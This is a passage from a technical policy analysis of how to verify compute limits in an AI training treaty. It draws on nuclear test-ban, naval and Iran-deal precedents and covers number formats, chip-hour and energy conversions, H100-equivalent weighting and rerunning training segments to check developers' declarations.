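
When the two estimates differ, Erben and colleagues would use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is above the mean by the same factor. The annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean.

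Averaging is reasonable if both estimates contain honest errors and neither method is known to be better. But a developer reporting its compute under a ban benefits only from underestimates. Suppose it performs 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the proposed limit, and its hardware records give that figure correctly, but it submits a design-based estimate that is ten times too low. The gap between the two estimates would be just small enough to pass the study's tenfold test for non-compliance.

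| How the treaty combines the figures | Official total | Result under a limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Higher figure | 2.0 × 10^24 | Violation |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.1 × 10^24 | Violation |
| Geometric mean | 6.3 × 10^23 | Permitted |
| Harmonic mean | 3.6 × 10^23 | Permitted |

If the higher figure is used, a developer gains nothing by falsifying only one estimate. The draft by Scher and colleagues already has a similar rule for number formats, under which a developer must count either the operations it performed or their 16-bit equivalent, "whichever is higher". But using the higher figure penalizes honest developers whose higher estimate is the wrong one. If the two estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, such a developer would have to stop at about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP to stay within the limit.

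### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Its 150-kiloton limit led to a long quarrel over how to convert seismic readings into yields. The fullest account of what followed is *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Both writers are critical of the American government's conduct, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

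Seismologists first averaged the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude. They then converted it into a yield with the formula

M = A + B × log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude and q the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that the United States derived from explosions of known size, mainly its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath a test site.

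This correction mattered a great deal because hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American test of the same yield. The Americans had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

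When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported several Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The next year, its scientific panel accepted that a bias correction was needed, but recommended only about half the value that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Tests close to the limit therefore tended to look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed these accusations on the failure to account properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine reach the same conclusion, and write that the spread of Soviet results was consistent with compliance.

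Inspectors of AI training would face a similar choice when converting chip-hours into operations. If they assumed 60% utilisation to avoid missing violations, they would record the reference run, which achieved 40%, as 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer well within the limit could then appear to have broken it. If they assumed 30%, they would undercount the run's operations, and the same error would let some violations pass.

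### What an error of a factor of two means

The seismic method had a stated accuracy of a factor of two, so for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Sceptics thought this disqualified the treaty, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports their argument that it was "basically unverifiable".

But a large measurement error doesn't let a country safely cheat by the same amount. According to van der Vink and Paine, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of appearing to be over 600. The testing country couldn't know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and every further test would increase its risk of being caught.

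This reassurance applies only to random errors that the testing country can't control. A developer knows its own utilisation and can change it, along with the number format and the clock speed. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation and a developer achieves 60%, it can consistently do 50% more training than they calculate. In the earlier example with an electricity meter, the possible totals ranged from 0.76 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This range is narrower than the seismic one, but a developer could deliberately work at the high end.

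Seismologists could also reduce random error by combining independent methods. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n)

If two methods are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and adding a third such method reduces it to 1.5. Adding methods doesn't remove an error that they all share, such as a wrong bias correction. Combining two compute estimates therefore doesn't help if both rely on the same false token count, but combining a meter reading with a chip register from a different source might.

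### Calibration and the on-site method

The obvious remedy was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. To allow this, the original protocol called for each country to supply data on two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Several senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988, twelve years after they began observing the limit.

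Meanwhile, the Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians would lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The explosion's shock wave would crush the cable, and the wave's speed would indicate the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But this method had conversion problems too. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in a 1988 study that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate.

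The two countries tried out the methods together in 1988. They had to agree on a verification system before ratification, and these Joint Verification Experiments let experts from both sides assess the measurements, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty, although their preferred method gave the higher reading.

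Both figures could have been honest measurements of the same lawful explosion, since 140 is well within a factor of 1.3 of the CORRTEX reading. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that gave each side the right to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. The US Senate consented to ratification that September.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over accuracy mostly served officials who opposed any further restrictions on testing. They cite a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues valued CORRTEX's limitations because debate over the method delayed a complete ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could obstruct it in the same way by disputing its conversion factor.

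The comparison with computing fails in three ways. Seismic stations around the world readily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. A test site's geology also stays the same, so one calibration remains useful for years, whereas a developer can change its software overnight. Finally, yield is a physical quantity that does not depend on the treaty's rules, while a model's total operations depend on rules about synthetic data, distillation and much else. AI inspectors would have one advantage, because a large training run lasts for weeks and they could repeat a measurement during it.

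### Tonnage in 1922 and uranium in 2015

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each. A ship's weight varies with its load, so the parties agreed on a "standard displacement", the weight of the ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This was an agreed accounting rule, like the European rule that leaves repeated calculations out of training compute, and a naval attaché could not read the figure from an instrument. The treaty also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to an existing battleship for protection against aircraft and submarines. The separate cap on further training of existing AI models has a similar purpose.

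Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's exchange of ship inventories as a precedent for their chip register. It is also a precedent for dual reporting, because each country had to declare a new ship's length, beam and draught along with its displacement. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so these dimensions limit how heavy it can be. Foreign observers could estimate the length and beam, which made them a better check than a second calculation from a developer's private records would be.

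Even so, the treaty provided for no inspections, and Italy's Zara-class cruisers of the early 1930s exceeded its 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. The analogy with computing fails mainly because a warship can still be measured after it is built. Inspectors can count the parameters of a finished AI model, but that count doesn't reveal how many tokens the model processed in training.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set two separate limits. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form usable in reactors and bombs. All of them had to be IR-1s, Iran's oldest type. For fifteen years, Iran also had to keep its stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

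The number of centrifuges determined how fast Iran could enrich uranium, and the stockpile determined how much of a head start it had. Limits on both were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The paired limits on AI clusters and training runs follow the same logic. Because both of Iran's limits were binding, nobody had to decide which one prevailed. In July 2019, more than a year after the United States left the agreement, international inspectors confirmed that the stockpile had passed the 300-kilogram limit.

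Uranium is much easier to account for than computing. Inspectors can weigh and sample a uranium stockpile, but operations leave no material to measure. The ratio between chemical forms of uranium is also fixed, so 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride always contain about 203 kilograms of uranium. There is no fixed ratio between chip-hours and operations. The centrifuge limit was simple partly because it applied to one old type of centrifuge, whereas a limit on AI clusters has to cover many types of chips, including future ones.

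### Which figure prevails

The strongest objection to using two units is that they will sometimes give different results. A declarant could report 9 × 10^23 FLOP while an inspector's conversion of the electricity reading gives 1.3 × 10^24, and each side could then insist on the figure that suited it. A limit written in chip-hours or megawatt-hours would avoid this dispute, but it would be a worse guide to what the model can do.

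Separate limits reduce the problem because breaking one is a violation even if the others are met. An owner of 24 unregistered H100s couldn't defend itself by showing that it had used them for only 10^21 operations. If the treaty instead set a single limit and used a second quantity as evidence, it would have to specify in advance how much weight to give that evidence.

One workable rule is to keep operations as the legal unit and accept a measurement in another unit as proof only when every plausible conversion gives the same verdict. The next table applies this rule to the earlier electricity example, using the same ranges for power draw and MFU.

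| Electricity used by the run | Range of possible operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 560 MWh | Entirely below 10^24 FLOP | The reading supports the declaration |
| 560 to 1,310 MWh | Includes 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors ask for further evidence |
| Above 1,310 MWh | Entirely above 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors presume a violation unless the declarant disproves it |

The middle band is wide, and many lawful runs would fall into it. At the typical power draw of training servers, 10^24 operations would use 570 to 760 megawatt-hours. A developer that used 760 could do only about 7.4 × 10^23 operations of training before it had to provide more evidence. Having to provide more evidence is still a milder penalty than being falsely accused, and better calibration would narrow the band.

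The parties should do that calibration before the agreement takes effect, to avoid repeating the mistake of 1974. They could run training jobs of known size on each common type of cluster while both sides recorded the chip-hours and electricity used, and put the resulting conversion factors in an annex. They would also need a way to revise those factors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would propose changes to definitions and inspection methods, but the United States and China could each veto them. Either country could therefore keep an outdated factor that benefited it.

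Small overruns need a rule as well. The test-ban treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly. Developers can stop a training run when it reaches a planned number of operations, so they have a weaker claim to such an allowance. Allowing for the inspectors' measurement error would make more sense than letting training runs exceed the limit itself.

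These rules wouldn't settle every disagreement, and the treaty would have to say what happens to the chips during a dispute. The draft requires hardware to be switched off if inspectors can't verify its use. This gives the declaring party a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, but it also gives a rival a reason to remain unconvinced, especially if the rival's own chips are still running. Someone other than the rival would therefore have to decide when the evidence was sufficient.

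## How number formats and new chips change each unit

A conversion factor that inspectors calibrate today could be badly wrong within a few years, because chips keep getting faster and developers keep moving to number formats with fewer bits. The reference run takes about 10^24 operations on any chip, but it takes fewer chip-hours and less electricity with almost every new generation of chips. A fixed limit in either chip-hours or energy therefore permits more training over time. Counter readings are as stable as the operation count, as long as the inspector knows which number format the chips used.

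### What a number format is

A chip stores a floating-point number using one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest for the digits. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 covers a wider range with fewer digits. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, so an FP4 number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6.

To make such coarse numbers usable, the chip gives each small block of them a shared multiplier. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA, describes the company's version, which uses blocks of 16 numbers. Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. The chip divides the whole block by 2, which turns 12 into 6, the highest value the format can represent. A 5 in the same block becomes 2.5, which the chip must round to 2 or 3. Multiplying by 2 again then gives 4 or 6 instead of 5.

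Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The same wires and memory deliver twice as many numbers per second, and circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. An H100 has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 1,980 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format.

The rule is only approximate, because designers choose how much of the chip to devote to each format. NVIDIA's GB300 multiplies FP4 numbers three times as fast as FP8 ones. An older AMD chip described in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) has no FP4 circuits, so storing parameters in FP4 saves memory but adds the work of unpacking them into another format before use.

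"FP4 training" still uses longer number formats for part of the work. In NVIDIA's method, most multiplications take 4-bit inputs, but the chip adds the products in 32 bits and the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. About 15% of the network stays in a longer format.

### How well models train in short formats

Researchers test a format by training two models on the same data, one of them in a longer format, and comparing their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. FP8 has worked well in some training runs but not all. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports matching test scores for an 8-billion-parameter model after 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model of the same name, reports that switching the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens made training 26% faster. About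 300 billion tokens later the loss rose substantially, and the developers switched back.

Most of the large FP4 experiments come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the gap between FP4 and BF16 was smaller for the larger of two models. In the largest run, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them used per token, on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula, this took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit in the MIRI draft.

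NVIDIA copied the partly trained Nemotron 3 Ultra at three points, continued training each copy in the 16-bit format BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured how much lower the loss was than with FP4. Because NVIDIA didn't train a 16-bit version from the start, this comparison could miss lasting damage from the earlier FP4 training.

Other FP4 results, including those in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) and *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), come from shorter runs and are weaker evidence. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues found in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) that the ranking of FP4 methods doesn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often look better at first.

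| Source | Format | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Excess loss over the longer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* | FP8 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | Under 0.5% (in perplexity, a related measure) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | FP4, against FP8 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then just above 1.5% near the end |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | FP4 | 3 billion and 8 billion | Up to 25 trillion | Under 1% and under 0.6% |
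| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | FP4 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | FP4 | 8 billion and 3 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% and under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | FP4 | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87 to about 4%, depending on the method |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | FP4 | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |

The gaps have had little visible effect on abilities. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter FP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, against 62.62% for the version trained in FP8, although it did about three points worse on coding. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching from FP4 to FP8 late in training lowered the loss but didn't improve the test scores.

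Better methods still haven't removed one limit of FP4. When Agrusa and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. It succeeded when they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16.

In the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls with the 0.05th power of compute. By that law, if FP4 raises loss by 1%, a 16-bit run could reach the same loss with roughly 18% fewer operations. Later scaling laws, which assume a minimum possible loss, imply a bigger penalty for FP4. But an FP4 operation still seems to be worth well over half as much as a 16-bit one, and new chips perform four to nine times as many FP4 operations per second as 16-bit ones. Developers therefore have a strong reason to switch to FP4, whatever unit a treaty uses.

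### Three ways to weight an operation

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because, for a given number of operations, an FP32 model performs only marginally better than an FP16 one.

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts the total number of operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. If operations are converted by bit length, one FP32 operation counts as two, and an FP8 or FP4 operation still counts as one.

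A third weighting comes from Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that the United States uses in its export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, and the bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Nobody has proposed a training limit in these terms, but a treaty could weight operations the same way. The next table applies all three weightings to the reference run, with the last column divided by 16 so that an FP16 operation counts as one.

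| Format | Equal weights | Higher of total and FP16 equivalent | Weighted by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| FP4 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Weighting by bit length lets developers do more operations under the same limit when they use a shorter format. Under a limit of 10^24, a developer using FP4 throughout could train the 70-billion-parameter model on 9.6 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion. That would take 4 × 10^24 actual operations, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. Keeping 15% of the operations in 16-bit format would reduce the advantage, but the reference run would still count as only 3.6 × 10^23. Since the FP4 model would be almost as good as a 16-bit one, this weighting would let developers train considerably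 better models without breaking the limit.

If operations are weighted by bit length, inspectors wouldn't need to know the number format. An H100 has the same TPP in FP16 and FP8, because in FP8 it performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Inspectors could multiply chip-hours by TPP and utilisation to get the weighted total in either format. Under the other two rules, inspectors starting from chip-hours would have to establish the format first.

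The MIRI rule gives no reward for using fewer than 16 bits and penalises FP32, which few developers of large models would choose anyway. The penalty may still be useful because a programmer can sometimes pack two low-precision multiplications into one high-precision multiplication, which would count as a single operation if all formats had equal weight.

All three rules need to define an operation's format, because a model's numbers can be stored in one format and multiplied in another. During one stage of training described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software rounds many parameters to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. The chip performs FP8 operations, so a treaty should define the format by the inputs to the multiplication, using the longer format if the two inputs differ in length.

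### Integers and 1-bit models

A limit on floating-point operations might not cover whole-number (integer) arithmetic. In 2024, Heim advised the EU to write "operations" without specifying a type. The American executive order in effect did this by covering "integer or floating-point operations", but the AI Act kept "floating-point operations". Nearly all training uses floating-point numbers today, but a developer that moved most of the work to 8-bit integers could argue that most of its operations fell outside the limit. Heim's wording removes that argument and has no drawbacks.

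The question is most pressing for 1-bit models. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma et al., 2023) describes a language model in which the parameters in most of the large multiplications are either +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips its sign, so the chip can replace nearly all the multiplications in the forward pass with additions.

Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models like BitNet, the formula 6 × P × D could shrink to 0.16 × P × D. They derive the new coefficient from estimates of energy use. For a 30-billion-parameter model on 7-nanometre chips, Wang and colleagues estimate 7.66 units of energy for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 for BitNet. Dividing 6 by the ratio of these two figures, 38.3, gives 0.16.

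This figure compares energy use, not the number of operations. The chip still performs about one 8-bit addition for every parameter and token, and the arithmetic uses less energy mainly because each addition uses little energy. Erben and colleagues describe the energy figures as picojoules per operation, whereas Wang and colleagues give them in joules for processing 512 tokens. The ratio is the same either way, but it covers only the forward pass. The backward pass uses gradients (the corrections that training calculates), which BitNet keeps in high precision.

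Counting the steps gives a coefficient of four, 25 times the suggested one. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes one addition instead of two operations. Passing the error back to the preceding layer also takes one addition, since it uses the same +1 and −1 parameters. Calculating the correction to the parameter still takes a multiplication and an addition. Ordinary chips have no circuits for 1-bit parameters, so they would probably perform all six operations.

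*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. At four to six operations per parameter per token, the training took 3.2 × 10^22 to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and would require approval under the MIRI draft. With the coefficient of 0.16 instead, it would count as 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP and need no approval.

An energy-based coefficient would also depend on the chip's manufacturing process and the size of the model. It would be 0.19 with the older 45-nanometre figures from Wang and colleagues, and 0.21 for their 6.7-billion-parameter model at 7 nanometres. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) estimates a 71.4-fold energy saving for a later version of the design, which would lower the coefficient to 0.08. Erben and colleagues themselves recommend calculating the operations actually performed, and a treaty should do that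 instead of using their coefficient.

### Two utilisation figures for DeepSeek-V3

The format also changes the result of the hardware formula, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained the model in a mixture of formats built around FP8, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

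The model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP amount to 33% utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the FP8 peak. Both figures would be slightly higher for pre-training alone, because the hours include some later training. Each percentage is valid only with the peak speed used to calculate it.

An inspector who didn't know the utilisation and assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, would get 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak. With the FP8 peak, they would get 9.9 × 10^24, three times the design-based figure and just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the format in which the model trained. That is sensible when utilisation is measured, but assuming 50% is much less realistic with the FP8 peak than with the 16-bit peak.

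For a run that mixes formats, no single advertised peak is right. If a share s of the operations is in FP4 and the rest is in 16-bit format, the highest possible average speed is

H = 1 ÷ (s ÷ H₄ + (1 − s) ÷ H₁₆)

where H₄ and H₁₆ are the chip's peaks in the two formats. On NVIDIA's GB200, these are 10,000 and 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. With 85% of operations in FP4, the combined peak is 6,900 trillion. On the GB300, which is 50% faster in FP4 but no faster in 16-bit formats, it is 8,600 trillion, an improvement of only 24%.

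DeepSeek's chip-hours also show that a higher peak speed can make little difference in practice. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits algorithms with much of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, and the arithmetic supports this. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and about 11.5 times as many operations. Operations per chip-hour were therefore almost the same for both models, although DeepSeek's main format, FP8, had twice the peak speed. Slower connections and a sparse network may have offset most of the gain from FP8.

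### What a fixed allowance buys on newer chips

The next table uses chipmakers' published peak speeds, in trillions of FLOP/s. It excludes the doubled figures that some chipmakers advertise for data with many zeros. The last two columns show how many operations the reference run's 707,000 chip-hours would yield at 40% utilisation.

| Chip and year | 16-bit peak | Peak in the shortest format | 707,000 chip-hours, 16-bit | 707,000 chip-hours, shortest format |
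|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 (FP16) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 990 | 1,980 (FP8) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 1,307 | 2,615 (FP8) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| NVIDIA GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 (FP8) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
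| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,517 | 10,066 (FP4) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (2025) | 2,500 | 15,000 (FP4) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

AMD's chip for 2026, the MI455X, has an announced FP4 peak of 40,000, slightly above Rubin's. The FP4 figures in the last column are too high for real training runs, which keep some layers in 16-bit format and tend to have lower utilisation with shorter formats. Still, a chip-hour limit written for the V100 would have allowed 32 times as much 16-bit training nine years later, and up to 280 times as much with a switch to FP4.

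Chip-hours also depend on what counts as a chip. Each GB200 processor consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, and NVIDIA counts the pair as one chip. The company first called its Rubin server rack the NVL144, counting the pieces, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting the packages. A treaty would have to specify one convention, or a manufacturer could halve its customers' chip-hours by joining two chips.

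Computation per unit of energy changes more slowly than computation per chip-hour, because faster chips also draw more power. The table below divides each chip's peak speed by its rated power. It assumes an allowance of 495 megawatt-hours at the chips, the energy 707,000 H100-hours would use at the rated 700 watts, and again assumes 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Trillion FLOP per joule, 16-bit | Trillion FLOP per joule, shortest format | 495 MWh, 16-bit | 495 MWh, shortest format |
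|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| MI300X | 750 | 1.74 | 3.49 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8.33 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| MI355X | 1,400 | 1.80 | 7.19 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 1.79 | 10.7 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

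From the V100 to the GB200, 16-bit speed rose twentyfold but operations per joule rose only fivefold. The GB300 is less efficient than the GB200 in 16-bit formats. The amount of training allowed under a fixed energy limit would therefore grow more slowly than under a fixed chip-hour limit, as long as the number format stayed the same. Using FP4, a GB300 can do up to 26 times as much training as a V100 with the same electricity. These ratios compare advertised maximums, and the efficiency of any one chip also varies with its data and settings.

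Drafters could lower a chip-hour or energy limit on a schedule, but they would have to guess how fast chips will improve and when developers will adopt each number format. They wouldn't have to guess either for an operation limit, but all three limits would still need adjusting as training methods improve.

### H100-equivalents as a repair

A treaty can correct for faster chips by giving each type a weight in H100-equivalents. A GB200 chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000, against 15,840 for an H100, so it counts as about 2.5 H100s. At that weight, 280,000 GB200 hours count as 707,000 H100-equivalent hours, and both amounts of chip time provide the same training at equal utilisation in 16-bit format. Inspectors only need a list of chip types and their weights, which the parties can extend as new chips appear.

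The H100-equivalent weight doesn't correct for a change of format on the same chip. The MIRI draft estimates that sixteen H100s, its cap for unregistered clusters, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in FP8 at 50% utilisation. In FP16 at the same utilisation they would need four years, although they count as 16 H100-equivalents in both cases.

Chips that gain speed in only one format are a bigger problem, because the draft's two definitions give different results for them. A GB300 has a TPP of 40,000 in 16-bit format, or 2.5 H100-equivalents, and 60,000 in FP4, or 3.8 H100-equivalents. The American export rules use a chip's highest TPP, and a treaty would need to specify whether it does too. The next table shows how many chips an owner could keep in an unregistered cluster under each reading, and how long those chips would take to perform 10^24 FLOP at 50% of their peak speed in the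 shortest format.

| Chip | Chips allowed by 16-bit TPP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chips allowed by highest TPP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 24 months | 16 | 24 months |
| GB200 | 6 | 13 months | 6 | 13 months |
| GB300 | 6 | 8 months | 4 | 13 months |
| Rubin | 3 | 7 months | 1 | 22 months |

Neither reading reliably preserves the two-year delay. TPP gives an FP4 operation a quarter the weight of a 16-bit one, while the limit on training runs counts them equally. To make the two limits match, the draft could define each chip's rating as its highest speed in any format suitable for training, relative to the H100's 1,980 trillion FLOP/s. The cluster limit would then allow three GB200 chips or two GB300s. A single Rubin chip would exceed it, so every owner of one would have to register. Registration would be a heavy burden if such chips became common in small businesses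 and universities.

A weight based on arithmetic speed also leaves out memory speed. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a great deal of text, and during generation the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so its arithmetic speed hardly matters. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to stay under American limits on TPP. Its 16-bit peak is only 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. An owner could keep 107 H20s under the cluster limit. Together they would read memory eight times as fast as sixteen H100s and could generate training text for a reinforcement-learning run much faster. Adding memory speed to the formula would capture this advantage, but the result would no longer convert neatly into operations.

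## What inspectors can establish for themselves

Inspectors can read an electricity meter or count chips without the declarant's help, but they cannot determine from either which model the chips were training or how many operations the training took. For that, they have to examine the developer's records and find a way to verify them.

Inspectors need to know whether a declared training run happened as described, and whether the same chips did anything else. Baker and colleagues adapted these two questions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. A dishonest developer might understate a run's operations to keep it under the limit. It might also overstate its permitted work to hide another run, so that the permitted work seemed to fill all the available chip time.

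### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training is a long series of small updates. Each depends on the model's current state, the next batch of data and the training code, so inspectors can repeat a few short stretches of a run and see whether they get the same results. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, and Shavit's scheme uses it to match chip snapshots to declared runs. *SciCheck* (2026) sets out a clear version of the procedure:

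1. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, it saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the data used and the parameters at the end. The checkpoint contains the parameters and the optimiser state, which is the extra data the software needs to continue training.
2. The developer hashes these records, combines the hashes into a single short code and publishes it. Any later change to a record would no longer match the code.
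3. Random numbers that didn't exist before publication determine which segments the inspectors will check. The developer keeps those segments and can delete the rest.
4. The inspectors load a starting checkpoint on a machine they trust and repeat the segment with the same data.
5. They measure how far their final parameters are from the developer's, and divide this by the distance the parameters moved during the segment.

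In *SciCheck*, the developer publishes a code after each full pass through the data. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, so its developer would have to publish codes more often.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the reference run processes four million tokens per step, so that it has 600,000 steps, or 6,000 segments of 100 steps each. If the developer had falsified 10% of the segments, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one false segment. Rerunning 22 segments would take about 2,600 H100-hours, less than 0.4% of the original run. If only 2% were false, the inspectors would need to rerun 114 segments, taking about 13,400 H100-hours, for the same chance.

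Rerunning also lets inspectors count operations themselves. They can measure the operations in one segment, with software or with the chip's counters, and multiply by the number of segments. The counters are more trustworthy in a rerun than in the developer's data centre, because the developer has no access to the chips used for the rerun.

### Records that are false but reproducible

A successful rerun shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but the developer might have got the result another way. Choi and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a method called proof-of-training-data. It requires a record to be "unique", meaning nobody could feasibly produce it without doing the declared training.

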